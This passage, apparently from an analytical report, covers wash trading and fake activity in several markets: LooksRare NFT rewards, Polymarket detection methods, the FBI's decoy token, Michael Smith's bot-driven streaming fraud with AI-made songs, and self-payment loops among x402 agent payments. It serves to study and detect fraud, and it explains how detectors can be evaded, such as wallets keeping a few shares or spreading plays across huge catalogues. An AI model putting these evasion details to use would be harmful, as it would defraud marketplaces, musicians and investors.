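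None of these cases involved ratings that agents give one another. An operator that sells services through agents could well count as a business under the rule, but whether a program's rating counts as a consumer review is less clear. The agency would also have to find the operator. The operator of a closed loop may have only wallets to trace, whereas Premium Home Service had a registered company and more than 7,600 phone numbers.

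### When the buyers are software

Xu's team and He's team both began by finding where sellers recruited. An operator that uses its own software agents as buyers doesn't recruit anyone, so investigators have no task listings to copy or Facebook groups to join. This also makes detectors harder to test. He and colleagues could measure their classifier's errors because they had watched particular sellers buying reviews. An investigator on an agent marketplace may have only a list of accounts that look suspicious, and a classifier trained on that list will mostly reproduce the investigator's suspicions, whether or not they are correct.

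Colluding agents also don't need to fake a delivery with an empty parcel. When one agent buys a weather lookup from another, the seller really does deliver the forecast, even if both have the same operator. Checking delivery would have exposed most of the fake sales on Taobao, but it would pass every wash trade in the loop.

Detectors may also lose the signal from shared reviewers, though this is less certain. Wallets are so cheap that an operator with ten sellers can give each one its own 30 buyers, so that no two sellers share a customer. But each buyer would then buy from only one seller, like the 30 that served Revenue Cell, and that is also unusual, although an honest agent that needs only one service looks the same. The operator can disguise this pattern by having its buyers also buy from outsiders, which costs real money, or from its other sellers, which brings back the clusters of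 shared customers.

Sharing would also return if marketplaces gave little weight to ratings from new accounts. Workers on Taobao paid 20 to 50 cents for accounts with some history and took turns using them. An operator who had spent months building up such accounts would want to use each one more than once. Some operators will reuse identities anyway out of carelessness. Premium Home Service could have used another name for free, yet Lance Smith allegedly reviewed 29 of its firms.

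The money may be easier to follow than it was on Amazon, where refunds went through PayPal and the marketplace couldn't see them. On a public ledger the whole loop of payments is visible, unless the operator breaks the trail by moving the money through an exchange, which adds some fees and delay.

Complaints from disappointed customers also remain as evidence, if the operator eventually sells to real ones. These complaints arrive late, and the operator can bury them under new reviews. One customer of Premium Home Service posted a negative review and then watched a handful of new five-star reviews appear above it. An operator who only wants a reward pool never serves outsiders, so there are no customers to complain.

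## Wash trading on LooksRare and Polymarket

LooksRare, a marketplace for non-fungible tokens (NFTs), opened on January 10, 2022. NFTs are unique entries on a public ledger that usually represent ownership of an image. Every day, LooksRare divided a set number of its own LOOKS tokens among traders in proportion to how much they had bought and sold, so traders could collect rewards without finding a customer. *The Dark Side of NFTs* (2023) puts the peak of NFT wash trading at January 11, the day after LooksRare opened.

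### When trading with yourself pays

LooksRare charged a 2% fee on each sale and rewarded both the buyer and the seller, so anyone who secretly traded with themselves collected both rewards. *The Dark Side of NFTs* gives the example of an image that sold for 91 ether, the currency of the Ethereum ledger. Each side received about $3,500 in LOOKS. If ether was worth about $3,400, the fee was about $6,200, which is about $800 less than the combined rewards. An honest buyer and seller would have shared that gain, while one person with two accounts could have repeated the sale and kept about $800 each time, less network charges.

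In *A Game of NFTs*, La Morgia, Mei and colleagues (2022) traced two accounts on LooksRare that sold the same NFT to each other eight times in under an hour, for a recorded total of 5,734 ether, or about $19.3 million. The accounts paid about $388,000 in marketplace fees and network charges, and received LOOKS tokens worth $1.49 million. Because the reward was 7.7% of sales and the fee was 2%, they made $1.1 million without selling anything to anyone else.

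The reward rate depended on how much other people were trading. If the day's pool of LOOKS is worth *P* dollars and the site's total sales are *V*, each dollar of sales earns *P*/*V*. Trading with yourself is profitable while *P*/*V* is above 0.02, so it stops being profitable when total sales reach 50 times the value of the pool. Suppose the pool is worth $10 million and real sales are $20 million. Competing wash traders would keep adding sales until the total reached $500 million, 96% of which would be fake.

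Those numbers are invented, but the measured ones are similar. *Unveiling Wash Trading in Popular NFT Markets* (Niu, Li and colleagues, 2024) classified 94.5% of LooksRare's volume as wash trading. La Morgia and colleagues, whose data stop on January 18, 2022, confirmed 84.8% of the volume as wash trading, or $3.3 billion in little more than a week. Niu and colleagues classified only 22.1% of transactions as wash trades, so most sales were apparently genuine, and a small number of very large fake ones made up most of the volume.

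X2Y2, which also paid rewards and charged a fee of only 0.5%, had a wash share of 84.2%. The comparison with markets that paid no rewards is less certain. Niu and colleagues report a wash share of 25.1% for OpenSea, the largest of these markets, but they put its total volume at 37 billion ether, hundreds of times more than exists, so the units must be wrong. La Morgia and colleagues found a share of 0.49% for OpenSea.

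LooksRare reduced the daily reward in stages. The wash share stayed above 92% from January to April 2022, began to fall after a large cut in May and reached 69.5% by January 2023. The fall is consistent with the arithmetic, although crypto prices also crashed that May, which would have shrunk the pool's value anyway. *Non-fungible token transactions* (2022) reports that LooksRare also raised its fees and capped daily rewards, but found signs that many traders kept wash trading. The fee would have had to be almost 8% to make the $1.1 million trade unprofitable, and honest collectors would have paid it too.

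Of the 457 series of wash trades on LooksRare whose traders claimed their reward, 365 made money, with an average gain of over $1 million. La Morgia and colleagues put the total gain at $417 million, which is probably too high. They credited each series with all the LOOKS tokens in the accounts' next claim, so they would have counted the same tokens more than once if an account ran several series before claiming. The total implies rewards of roughly 14% of volume, nearly twice the rate in their example.

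The older way to profit is to push up an NFT's price with fake sales and then sell it to a real buyer. On three marketplaces without such rewards, wash traders who resold made a profit after fees only 50.4% of the time. Nearly two thirds of the wash trading series on these marketplaces ended without a sale to an outsider.

### Five tests and the honest traders who fail them

The most direct test is to look for the same account on both sides of a sale. La Morgia and colleagues found 942 cases, only 7.6% of the wash trading they confirmed, probably because some marketplaces block such sales and opening a second account is free. The test can also flag a large trading firm by mistake if two of its programs follow different strategies and one buys what the other is selling.

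Investigators look for closed loops, in which an NFT returns to an account that held it before. A loop alone is very weak evidence of wash trading. La Morgia and colleagues found 905,562 NFTs that had moved in a loop. After they excluded accounts belonging to exchanges, games and other services, and accounts run by automated contracts, 305,314 remained. Only 13,156 loops involved money. In the rest, nobody had paid anything, as when a collector moves a picture to a safer wallet and back. A stricter test also requires every participant to end with the same holdings and cash as before, apart from network charges. It flagged 3,121 cases, but it would also flag an honest pair who reversed a sale at the original price.

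Checking for a common funder identified more cases, 7,839 in all. In most of them, the funder was one of the accounts in the loop, and a single earlier payment from it to another member was enough to meet the test. Two friends would meet it if one had once lent the other some ether and they later traded an NFT back and forth. Wash traders can avoid the test by withdrawing their starting money from a large exchange. La Morgia and colleagues caught 2,777 cases only because the money later went to a common account.

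Many exchanges keep their customers' identities private, which rules out all of these tests. Cong, Li and colleagues (2021), in *Crypto Wash Trading*, instead examined the sizes of trades on 29 cryptocurrency exchanges. They checked three patterns that are common in real markets:

- The first digit of a trade's size is 1 about 30% of the time and 9 less than 5% of the time, a regularity called Benford's law.
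- People like to trade round amounts, so sizes cluster at multiples of 100 or 1,000 units.
- Very large trades become rarer at a steady rate, following what statisticians call a power law.

Regulated exchanges showed all three patterns. Lesser-known unregulated exchanges failed more than 60% of the tests, and better-known ones failed more than 20%.

Cong and colleagues also used the preference for round numbers to estimate how much volume was fake. Suppose regulated exchanges handle $2 of unrounded trades for every $1 of round ones, and an unregulated exchange reports $10 million in round trades and $90 million in unrounded ones. At the regulated ratio, it should have only $20 million in unrounded trades, so the remaining $70 million, or 70% of its total volume, looks fake. With the real ratios, the estimated fake share averaged 77.5% across unregulated exchanges. Exchanges had an incentive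 to fake volume because it improved their position on ranking sites, where faking 70% of volume moved an exchange up by 46 places.

Legitimate trading programs don't favor round numbers either. If an unregulated exchange attracts more of them than a regulated one does, this method counts their extra trades as fake. Cong and colleagues checked for such differences between exchanges, and their estimate of fake trading on the obscure exchanges stayed above 70%.

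The fifth test is synchronised timing, such as accounts that open together or trade within seconds of each other. Sirolly, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Network-Based Detection of Wash Trading*, found one wallet whose 1,811 trading partners had all appeared within the same 18 minutes. But they also note that, in a betting market on the 2012 US presidential election, two of the largest traders closed more than half of their positions within the same second. Those two were trading honestly, by exploiting small differences in price.

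### Scoring wallets by their trading partners

Sirolly and colleagues studied Polymarket, a site where people bet on events by trading "Yes" and "No" shares. A share pays $1 if its answer is correct and nothing otherwise. Polymarket charged no trading fees and did not check identities. Traders also expected it to launch its own token and give it to past users, perhaps based on how much they had traded. Polymarket confirmed the giveaway only in October 2025, so earlier wash traders had no guarantee of a reward.

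The usual tests for wash trading can fail when an outsider interrupts the trades. Two wallets named MAY175 and MAY176 passed the same 7,291 "No" shares back and forth 90 times in about half an hour, at 98 cents a share. Then a stranger's order matched one of theirs first, which left both wallets holding shares. A rule that looks for traders who end with exactly the position they started with can miss the whole sequence.

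The first of the new method's three steps gives each wallet an initial score between 0 and 1 for how consistently it gets rid of what it buys. A wallet "closes" a position when its holding falls to 0.5% or less of its previous peak. The score is the fraction of the wallet's trading in markets where it closed at least one position. Most wash traders score close to 1 because they need their money back for the next fake trade, but so do many honest professionals.

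The second step separates the two by looking at whom they trade with. Each wallet gets a new score:

new score = ½ × starting score + ½ × average score of its trading partners

The average is weighted by volume, so a partner who accounts for 90% of a wallet's trading gets 90% of the weight. Each round also changes the partners' scores, so the calculation has to be repeated until the scores settle. On the full Polymarket data, this took 12 rounds.

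Suppose five wallets trade in one market. The same operator controls A, B and C. D is an honest market maker, a trader who constantly buys and sells to earn the small gap between the buying and selling prices. E is an ordinary bettor who buys and waits for the result. A and B trade 55 shares with each other, and each trades 45 with C. D intercepts 10 of C's shares and trades 90 with E.

| Wallet | Starting score | After round 1 | After round 2 | Final score |
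|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (colluder) | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.99 |
| B (colluder) | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.99 |
| C (colluder) | 1 | 1 | 0.98 | 0.98 |
| D (market maker) | 1 | 0.55 | 0.78 | 0.71 |
| E (bettor) | 0 | 0.50 | 0.28 | 0.35 |

D starts with a score of 1, like the colluders. In round 1, its partners' average is only 0.1, because 10% of its trading is with C, which scores 1, and 90% is with E, which scores 0. D's new score is half of 1 plus half of 0.1, or 0.55. It recovers somewhat as E's score rises, but never gets back near the top. The colluders' scores hardly change, because their partners also have high scores.

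The last step picks a cut-off between 0.8 and 0.99 for each market, choosing the one at which the wallets that reach it trade least with those that don't. In this example, the cut-off is C's score of 0.98. A, B and C were involved in 155 shares of trading, and only the 10 that D intercepted, or 6.5%, went outside the group. The method flags nothing in a market where this figure exceeds 10%. It flags a trade only if both wallets reach the cut-off, so it flags 145 of the 245 shares, or 59%, and none of D's trades.

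A small change to the example defeats it. If A, B and C each kept 1% of their shares, they would never count as having closed a position, and all three would start at 0. In the other direction, two honest market makers who traded almost entirely with each other would both finish near 1. Sirolly and colleagues reduce this second risk by using a wallet's trades in every market, since two strangers are unlikely to keep meeting in all of them. (A payment for a service leaves no position to close, so the starting score would need a replacement before anyone could use the method on agents.)

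### How well the method works

By this method, wash trading made up 24.2% of the 29 billion shares traded on Polymarket between November 2022 and October 2025. It peaked at close to 60% of weekly volume in December 2024, fell below 5% by May 2025 and was back to about 20% in early October. Sports markets had the highest share, at 45% over the whole period.

No list of proven wash trades exists to check these figures against, so Sirolly and colleagues looked for groups of wallets linked by other evidence, such as similar names or direct transfers of money. They measured how much of each group's internal trading their method flagged, and compared the results with those of an older method that searches for closed loops with no net change in position.

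| Group | Wallets | Shares traded | Flagged by the new method | Flagged by the closed-loop method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| zhongxin | 492 | 517 million | 99.8% | 97.0% |
| Lander | 109,142 | 933 million | 93.3% | 0.0% |
| Fantasy | 514 | 109 million | 94.4% | 5.7% |
| TwoTrade | 890 | 82 million | 8.7% | 72.2% |
| monasa | 1,816 | 21 million | 0.0% | 30.0% |

The Fantasy wallets mixed real bets with their fake ones and sometimes held shares until the result, so the older method missed them but the new one caught them. The monasa group escaped detection with the trick described above. Its main wallet traded 6.7 million shares in a few hours and always kept at least 3,000. In the TwoTrade group, a few central wallets each traded with a series of disposable wallets that made only two trades each. Some disposable wallets still held shares when a loop failed to close, and their starting scores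 of 0 lowered the central wallets' scores.

The high scores in this table are somewhat less impressive than they look, because the researchers built some groups by starting with suspicious wallets and adding the ones they traded with most. This produces closed groups, which the method is designed to find. Direct transfers are better evidence because the method doesn't use them. They connect zhongxin and several other groups into a network of 1,028 wallets, whose starting money went through a single wallet called fengchu. The method flagged 99.9% of the network's internal trading.

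That network also shows how cheap wash trading is without fees. It traded $407 million and lost $511, about $1.26 per $1 million of volume. LooksRare's 2% fee would have been $20,000 per $1 million.

Another check uses speed and price, which the method does not use. Among wallets with high scores that had closed a position, 44% typically did so in under a minute, compared with 6% of those with low scores. The price had typically moved by less than a cent for 96% of the high scorers and 35% of the low scorers. These results fit wash trading well, but they would also fit a fast market maker.

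The headline figure depends on the settings used. A single cut-off of 0.99 for every market would give 18.0%, and 0.9 would give 29.2%. Sirolly and colleagues chose two of their settings partly because those settings caught groups that looked obviously strange in a set of example markets, which is reasonable but leaves room for their own judgement.

The figure also counts shares rather than dollars. A wash trader who wants many shares for little money will buy ones that are almost worthless. In a market on whether Nicolae Ciucă would win Romania's presidency, traders exchanged 326.5 million shares worth $2.6 million, and the method flagged 98.5% of them. Polymarket put a dollar sign in front of its share counts, so anyone who read this market's count as dollars would have overestimated the money traded more than a hundredfold.

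In the three largest markets, all on the 2024 US presidential election or the inauguration, the method found nothing because no cut-off separated the suspicious wallets clearly enough, so the result doesn't show that these markets were free of wash trading. Chaos Labs, a crypto research firm, had estimated that about a third of the volume in the presidential market was wash trading. The fall in detected wash trading in 2025 is also ambiguous, because Polymarket may have stopped the wash traders or they may have learned to avoid detection by keeping a few shares.

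Sirolly and colleagues recommend leaving flagged trades out of any token giveaway. A wrongly flagged market maker would miss out on tokens for those trades but could keep trading. They also suggest judging Polymarket by the value of shares that people still hold, since the same money can't count towards that total more than once. This would cost honest traders nothing, while a faker would have to tie up a dollar for every dollar they added to the total.

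### Why another study found 1%

Dubach (2026), in *The Anatomy of a Decentralized Prediction Market*, examined 600 Polymarket markets over 28 days in February and March 2026 and found a median wash share of 0.97%. The highest share in any market was 22.2%.

Dubach's rule is much narrower. It flags a trade if the same wallet is on both sides, or if two wallets trade and then swap roles in the same market within 128 ledger blocks (a little over four minutes). It would flag MAY175 and MAY176. But Sirolly and colleagues describe another scheme in which 95 shares went through 985 sales among 16 wallets, each selling to the next. The rule can miss all of these sales because no two wallets need to swap roles.

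Sirolly's team also tried a rule close to Dubach's, counting only pairs of wallets that opened and closed positions against each other within three minutes. It flagged 7.5% of Polymarket's volume over the whole period, less than a third of what their full method flagged. The choice of rule therefore explains much of the gap, but 7.5% is still far above 0.97%.

Using a median explains some of the remaining difference. Fewer than 10% of the markets in the earlier study had any flagged trades, so the median market had a wash share of zero. Wash trading can make up a quarter of a site's volume and still be absent from nearly all of its markets if wash traders concentrate on a few. The studies also cover different dates, with Dubach's data beginning more than a year after the peak.

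Dubach calls the result a lower bound because the rule misses more complicated schemes. That is probably right, but the rule could also flag honest trading, since two honest market makers can easily swap roles within four minutes. The two studies don't contradict each other, but the broader one is a better guide to how much of the site's volume was real.

### The FBI's decoy token

The FBI avoided having to prove which trades were fake by creating its own token. NexFundAI was a supposed crypto company with a website and a token that traded on Uniswap, an exchange on the Ethereum ledger. In 2024, undercover promoters asked trading firms to help NexFundAI attract investors.

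The U.S. Attorney's Office's *Eighteen Individuals and Entities Charged in International Operation Targeting Widespread Fraud* describes what the firms allegedly offered. ZM Quant proposed to trade ten or twenty times a minute from several wallets so the activity wouldn't look fake. MyTrade had a web page where clients could set how much daily wash trading they wanted, which it called "Volume Support". Its founder said that some exchanges waived their listing fees for tokens with enough volume, and that the client's profit had to come from other buyers losing money.

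According to the U.S. Attorney's Office's *Cryptocurrency Financial Services Firm Sentenced for Cryptocurrency "Wash Trading"*, an employee of a third firm, CLS Global, was just as frank, saying that the firm's algorithm traded with itself from multiple wallets and adding, "I know that it's wash trading". The firm's proposal included a picture of a dashboard that divided a token's volume into "CLS volume" and "external volume". Gotbit, a firm charged over a similar scheme, allegedly kept spreadsheets with the same division. Researchers studying wash trading on Polymarket had to work without records of this kind.

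A small amount of fake trading can make an inactive market look busy. The SEC, the US securities regulator, alleged that ZM Quant produced about $4,600 of fake volume in nine hours on May 31, 2024, which was 83.6% of all trading in the token during that time.

CLS Global pleaded guilty, and in April 2025 a court ordered it to pay $428,059 and barred it from US crypto markets during three years of probation. MyTrade's founder also pleaded guilty. The FBI has since repeated the operation with several more tokens. The IRS's *Ten foreign nationals charged in an international operation targeting cryptocurrency market manipulation* (2026) reports indictments against people from four firms, including Gotbit again.

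The decoy worked because the firms were selling wash trading to strangers and had to explain what they were selling. Police could similarly pose as a new seller on an agent marketplace and catch anyone who offered them fake purchases or ratings. This would not catch an operator that uses only its own agents.

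## AI-made songs played by automated listeners

Michael Smith, a musician in North Carolina, defrauded music streaming services from about 2017 to 2024. He uploaded hundreds of thousands of AI-generated songs to Spotify, Apple Music and other services, had thousands of automated accounts ("bots") play them, and collected the royalties. In *United States of America v. Michael Smith* (2024), the US Department of Justice charged him in September 2024 with taking more than $10 million.

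Smith pleaded guilty in March 2026 to one count of conspiracy to commit wire fraud. On October 6 a judge sentenced him to 18 months in prison, according to the US Department of Justice's *North Carolina Man Sentenced To 18 Months In Prison* (2026). Cooke (2026) reports in *Music industry welcomes eighteen month prison sentence for streaming fraudster* that prosecutors had wanted close to four years, and that this was the first US conviction for streaming fraud. Smith also agreed to forfeit $8,091,843.64, according to Curcio (2026) in *North Carolina Man Pleads Guilty in $8 Million AI Streaming Fraud Case*. That is less than the indictment alleged and less than the $12 million Smith boasted of in a February 2024 email, but it is the only total both sides accepted.

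### How a fake play takes money from a real musician

Streaming services generally set aside a percentage of their revenue and divide it in proportion to plays, rather than paying a fixed price per play. LooksRare divided its reward pool in proportion to trading in much the same way. Streaming services have one pool for songwriters and another for the people who record the songs. Smith owned both the songs and the recordings, so he was paid from both pools.

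Suppose a service has 100 subscribers who each pay $10 a month, and it puts 70% of the revenue, or $700, into a single pool. Ninety-nine subscribers are people who play 300 songs each a month. The last is a bot that plays its operator's songs 636 times a day, the rate Smith worked out for his own bots, or 19,080 times a month. The bot accounts for 39% of all plays, so its operator collects about $274 for a $10 subscription. The real musicians share the remaining $426, instead of the $693 they would have shared without the bot and its subscription.

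The operator profits because the service divides the pool without regard to which subscriber paid into it. If the service divided each subscriber's fee only among the songs that subscriber played, the bot could earn its operator at most $7 a month, a loss of $3, no matter how many songs it played. Some honest musicians would also earn less, mainly those whose fans listen to a lot of music, because each play by those fans would be worth less.

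Smith's lawyers told the court that the losses were "a drop in an ocean" and that no individual musician suffered meaningful harm, according to Novaknown's *Flagged as Abuse in 2018, Michael Smith's AI-song Bots Kept Getting Paid* (2026). The judge replied that the victims were the artists. The lawyers may have been right about individuals, since $8 million spread over a million musicians would be $8 each. But the total is still $8 million, and no musician would notice or complain about losing $8 over seven years.

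### A thousand accounts playing day and night

In October 2017 Smith emailed himself an estimate of what the bots could earn.

| Quantity | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Bot accounts | 52 cloud-computing accounts × 20 bots | 1,040 |
| Plays per day | 1,040 × 636 | 661,440 |
| Royalties per day | 661,440 × half a cent | $3,307.20 |
| Royalties per month | 30 days | $99,216 |
| Royalties per year | 365 days | $1,207,128 |

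The estimate held up well at first. In June 2019 he told two partners that the fake plays were earning about $110,000 a month. But half a cent a play was too high over the longer run. He later boasted of 4 billion plays and $12 million, which is 0.3 cents a play.

Smith bought email addresses in bulk and paid people in the United States and abroad to register streaming accounts under invented names. He chose family plans, the cheapest way to buy several accounts at once. A Manhattan firm issued him debit cards for dozens of nonexistent "employees" so that the subscriptions seemed to come from different people. The bots ran in browser tabs on rented computers, and Smith routed their connections through private networks to hide that he was operating all of them from his home. At times he had as many as 10,000 active accounts.

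From about 2020 to 2023 he used $1.3 million of his royalties to fund the cards, equal to about 16% of the sum he later forfeited. Once he had paid for a subscription, each further play was almost free, so the fee per fake job in the break-even condition was close to zero, and most of the cost of the fake listeners came from their identities. CMU's *American man pleads guilty to multi million dollar streaming fraud* describes this as the classic form of the fraud, in which royalties exceed the price of the subscriptions until somebody catches the fraudster.

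### Why he needed so many songs

Smith had a small catalogue of his own music, and concentrating the plays on it was risky. "If we get too many streams on one song it comes down," he wrote in 2019. He had already tried using a music publicist's catalogue, and then selling fake plays to other musicians for a fee or a share of their royalties, but neither gave him enough songs.

Spreading the same number of plays over more songs makes each song look less suspicious without reducing the income. The table shows the 661,440 daily plays from Smith's estimate divided among catalogues of different sizes.

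| Songs in the catalogue | Plays per song per day | Plays per account per day | Royalties per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 66,144 | 636 | $3,307 |
| 1,000 | 661 | 636 | $3,307 |
| 100,000 | 7 | 636 | $3,307 |

In the indictment, prosecutors exaggerated how much spreading plays across many songs lowers the count for each one. They wrote that a billion plays spread over tens of thousands of songs would come to only a couple per song, but the true figure is at least 10,000. Each song's daily count could still be low, because Smith had hundreds of thousands of songs and several years. If he had 500,000 songs, his 4 billion plays would average 8,000 per song over five years, or between four and five a day, which is unremarkable for an obscure song.

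The songs came from the head of an AI music company, whom the indictment does not name. Under a contract from February 2019, the company supplied 1,000 to 10,000 songs a month for the greater of $2,000 or 15% of the streaming revenue. The minimum price was therefore 20 cents to $2 a song, which 40 to 400 plays would cover at half a cent each.

The files arrived named with random strings of letters and numbers. Smith gave them randomly generated titles, such as "Zygotic Washstands", and performers, such as "Calm Knuckles". Either name might pass for the work of a small experimental band. But the catalogue, listed alphabetically, included "Zygosporic", "Zygotenes", "Zygotes" and "Zygotic", and anyone who saw that list would have doubted that a musician had written it.

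A fraudster can manage with fewer songs. Music Business Worldwide's *Streaming fraud man who pocketed $8m* describes a Danish man who used bots on 689 tracks. An appeal court raised his prison sentence from 18 to 24 months in 2025. A check on plays per song limits what 689 tracks can earn. But that check had worked partly because songs were slow and expensive to make, and Smith could buy them for less than the price of a coffee.

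### Who noticed

In March 2018, a distributor (a company that places musicians' work on streaming services) warned Smith that one of his songs fitted a pattern usually linked to fake plays. In October it told him that several services had reported abuse and that it planned to remove all his releases. Smith denied any fraud. In March 2019 a streaming service told a different distributor that it believed Smith had cheated. Smith demanded that the service reinstate his music and pay the money it had withheld.

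Those demands suggest that the service had already acted. At least one service stopped paying him for a time, so Novaknown's claim that the streaming services kept paying him until 2024 is too strong. The 2019 dispute also concerned "my two albums", and the first warning came months before he began streaming AI songs. Checks on individual songs seem to have caught him where he had few songs, while he kept earning from the much larger AI catalogue.

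Novaknown also argues that the October 2018 warning taught Smith to spread his plays across more songs. In an email dated October 4, he did write that he needed a great deal of content with few plays on each song. But he may well have had the idea before the warning. The indictment gives no exact day for the warning, so the email may have come first, and he had started working with the AI company that same year.

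The more effective challenge came from the Mechanical Licensing Collective (MLC), a nonprofit that collects and distributes one type of songwriting royalty from US streaming services. In March and April 2023 it stopped paying Smith and confronted him. Music Business Worldwide reports that the MLC had questioned how he could produce so much music so quickly. The question was about his total output, so no single song had to look odd to raise it. The MLC was also well placed to ask because it receives data from many services, whereas a distributor knows mainly about the songs it handles. Smith's representatives insisted that he had written everything himself and demanded proof of manipulation.

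By then, five years had passed since the first warning. Prosecutors brought charges about a year and a half later.

A simpler check, ranking payees by plays from family-plan accounts, might have worked sooner. In April 2023 alone, Smith's songs received 80.9 million such plays on YouTube Music, according to Tom's Hardware's *American jailed for commanding 10,000 bots to stream his own AI-generated songs*, which cites the Justice Department. Novaknown puts family-plan plays of Taylor Swift's whole catalogue that month at 9.3 million. Her full audience was presumably larger, but the ranking would have put Smith, an almost unknown musician, far above one of the most popular in the world. Agoragentic's auditors found Revenue Cell with the same kind of count.

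Checks on accounts could also have found signs of automation. A bot that plays 636 songs a day starts a new one every 2 minutes and 16 seconds around the clock, while a café that plays music for 12 hours might reach 200. But a limit on plays per account would not have been enough. Suppose a family plan costs $15 a month and covers six accounts, or $2.50 each. At half a cent a play, an account covers its cost with only 17 plays a day. A limit low enough to remove the profit would also cut off ordinary listeners who play a couple of albums. A service would do better to look for what the accounts have in common, such as cards from the same issuer or repeated plays of the same songs that nobody else plays.

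Payee totals are harder to disguise. Smith estimated that he collected $1.2 million a year, so keeping each payee below $1,000 a month would have required about 100 payees who could receive money and pass it to him. Cooke lists customer identity checks among the industry's defences, and they matter more for payees than for listeners because the distributor has to be able to pay each payee. An agent paid in stablecoins needs only another wallet to appear as a new payee, so a marketplace that relies on totals per payee would first have to make its sellers identify themselves.

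### What Deezer does about AI-made music

Deezer's *AI music toggle lets users filter content* (2026) reports that the French streaming service now receives nearly 90,000 fully AI-generated tracks a day, more than half of all uploads on peak days. These tracks account for only 1% to 3% of plays, and Deezer found that up to 85% of those plays were fraudulent in 2025.

If the 85% still applied, genuine listeners to AI-made tracks would account for between 0.15% and 0.45% of all plays on Deezer. That is a tiny audience for so many songs, as one would expect if many people were uploading music to play it to themselves. The share of uploaders who cheat could be lower than 85%, because one operator with Smith's bots could produce more plays than thousands of hobbyists whose songs nobody hears. The 85% also depends on Deezer's own fraud detector, and "up to" suggests that the usual share was lower.

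Deezer's software looks for signs in the audio that an AI model generated the whole track. The service labels these tracks and keeps them out of its recommendations, and listeners can filter them out. These measures would have done little to stop Smith, because his bots went straight to his songs and would have ignored a label. But an honest person who makes music with AI loses a main route to new listeners. A separate measure does hurt fraudsters. Deezer excludes plays it judges fraudulent when it calculates royalties, whether or not a person made the song.

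Audio detection could still help check payees' claims. Smith's representatives told the MLC in 2023 that none of his works were computer-generated, and a reliable detector run over his catalogue could have produced evidence to the contrary within hours.

Deezer has also tried to direct more money to musicians with a real following. The payment model it introduced in 2023 gave double weight to plays of musicians who had at least 1,000 plays a month from at least 500 different listeners. If Smith had spread the plays in his estimate over 100,000 invented performers, each would have had about 200 a month, too few to qualify for the double weight. But he could have met the threshold by using 19,000 performers and having each of his 1,040 bots play every performer once a month. An honest beginner with 300 devoted fans could not have met it, because it required 500 listeners.

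Mistakes by the two detectors have different consequences. If people upload 80,000 human-made songs in a day and Deezer's software mislabels one in a thousand as machine-made, 80 songs are left out of recommendations but still earn royalties. A musician wrongly flagged by the fraud detector loses money, and may have done nothing except hire a promoter without knowing how the plays would be produced. Smith tried to sell fake plays to other musicians. A malicious rival could also use bots to play someone else's songs.

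Such a musician and a cheat are hard to tell apart by what they say. Smith complained in 2019 that the streaming service had shown him no proof, given him no chance to defend himself and withheld money he was owed, and he blamed promotion companies that claimed to be legitimate. An innocent musician would make much the same complaint. Disclosing the evidence would help an innocent musician appeal, but it would also have let Smith see which bots to change.

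The rules may change again. Since Smith was sentenced, the US Copyright Office has opened an inquiry into fake plays and stolen royalties (Houghton, 2026, *US Copyright Office Probes Music Streaming Fraud*).

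## Counting real purchases among x402 payments

Smith had to keep buying subscriptions so that his bots could listen. An operator whose agents buy from each other through x402 often doesn't pay the network fee, because another company covers it. Crypto companies still cite the number of x402 payments as evidence that AI agents do real business. GOAT Network (2026) considers the protocol's payment history especially valuable because "it cannot be faked cheaply".

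Ling, Zhou and colleagues tested that belief in *How Agentic Is Agentic Commerce?*, published in July 2026. They counted 136.7 million x402 payments, worth $44.1 million, from September 17, 2025 to June 23, 2026 on Base, a network that Coinbase started. About 85% of the payments stayed within a single wallet or a group of linked wallets.

### What the ledger records

Suppose an agent wants a weather forecast that costs one cent.

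1. The agent asks the seller's server for the forecast.
2. The server answers with the web's code 402, "Payment Required", and states the price and the wallet to pay.
3. The agent signs an authorisation to move one cent of USDC, a widely used digital dollar, and repeats its request with the authorisation attached.
4. A company called a facilitator checks the authorisation, submits the payment to the ledger and pays the network fee.
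5. The server sends the forecast.

The ledger records only the fourth step. It lists the facilitator as the sender of the transaction, so anyone counting buyers has to look up who signed the authorisation. It doesn't show whether the forecast arrived or whether an AI model was involved in the purchase. *Who's Actually Paying?* (Hodge, 2026), a report by the crypto-tracing firm TRM Labs, points out that an ordinary scheduled script leaves the same record as an agent.

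Nothing on the ledger marks a payment as x402, so Ling and colleagues counted signed USDC authorisations submitted by any of 30 known facilitators. Without the list of facilitators, they would have counted less than 3% more payments, but the total value would have been $772 million instead of $44.1 million, because some very large transfers use the same kind of authorisation.

### Why honest agents look like wash traders

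Investigators of NFT and betting markets look for automation, repeated amounts and common funders, but honest agents show all three. An agent that checks a price every minute makes 1,440 purchases a day, each for the same tenth of a cent because that is the seller's price. Many honest agents share a funder, such as the platform that supplies their wallets. Most x402 payments are also plain transfers at a posted price, so there are no bids or offers to examine.

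Ling and colleagues ask whether the money ever reaches anyone outside the group. A facilitator passes the buyer's payment to the seller and never sends anything back, so if the seller's takings return to the wallet that funded the buyer, someone must have sent them there in a separate transfer. A firm that charges its own departments for an internal service might do this honestly, but those charges aren't sales to independent customers either.

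To apply the test, the researchers first grouped related wallets. They linked wallets that shared a funder, but only if that funder sent money almost exclusively to one group of buyers and the wallet those buyers paid. This condition keeps an exchange's customers from being grouped into one cluster. They also linked batches of wallets whose addresses had the same improbable pattern of characters, which suggests they were generated together. They then sorted every payment into one of three classes.

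| Class | What the ledger shows | Share of payments | Share of value | Average payment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fictitious | A wallet pays itself, or no money ever leaves the cluster | 21.20% | 54.08% | 82 cents |
| Internal | Buyer and seller are in the same cluster, but some of its money leaves | 63.78% | 16.82% | 9 cents |
| Unattributed | The seller is outside the buyer's cluster, or the buyer has no known cluster | 15.02% | 29.09% | 63 cents |

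The definition of the fictitious class is deliberately strict, so the 21.20% is a minimum. For example, if an operator controls one seller and ten buyers and keeps passing the same ten cents among them, the loop counts as fictitious. If the seller then spent a single cent elsewhere, the whole loop would move to the internal class.

Almost all of the fictitious payments came from three wallets that paid themselves. They started in mid-November 2025 and made 27.1 million payments in about two weeks, or roughly 21 a second, then all stopped within the same two seconds. The rest came mainly from four closed clusters, which moved $779,489 among their own wallets. Subtracting that sum from the fictitious total leaves about $23 million in self-payments, so more than half of all the money that x402 supposedly moved on Base went from a wallet to itself. Checking that the buyer and the seller had different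 addresses would have removed these self-payments.

The operators could gain from a high count because public sites such as x402scan rank services by completed payments and some tokens are marketed on x402's growth. They may also have been testing how many payments the system could handle. The ledger doesn't show which motive was behind the payments, but they are fabricated work in either case.

### The lnpay loop

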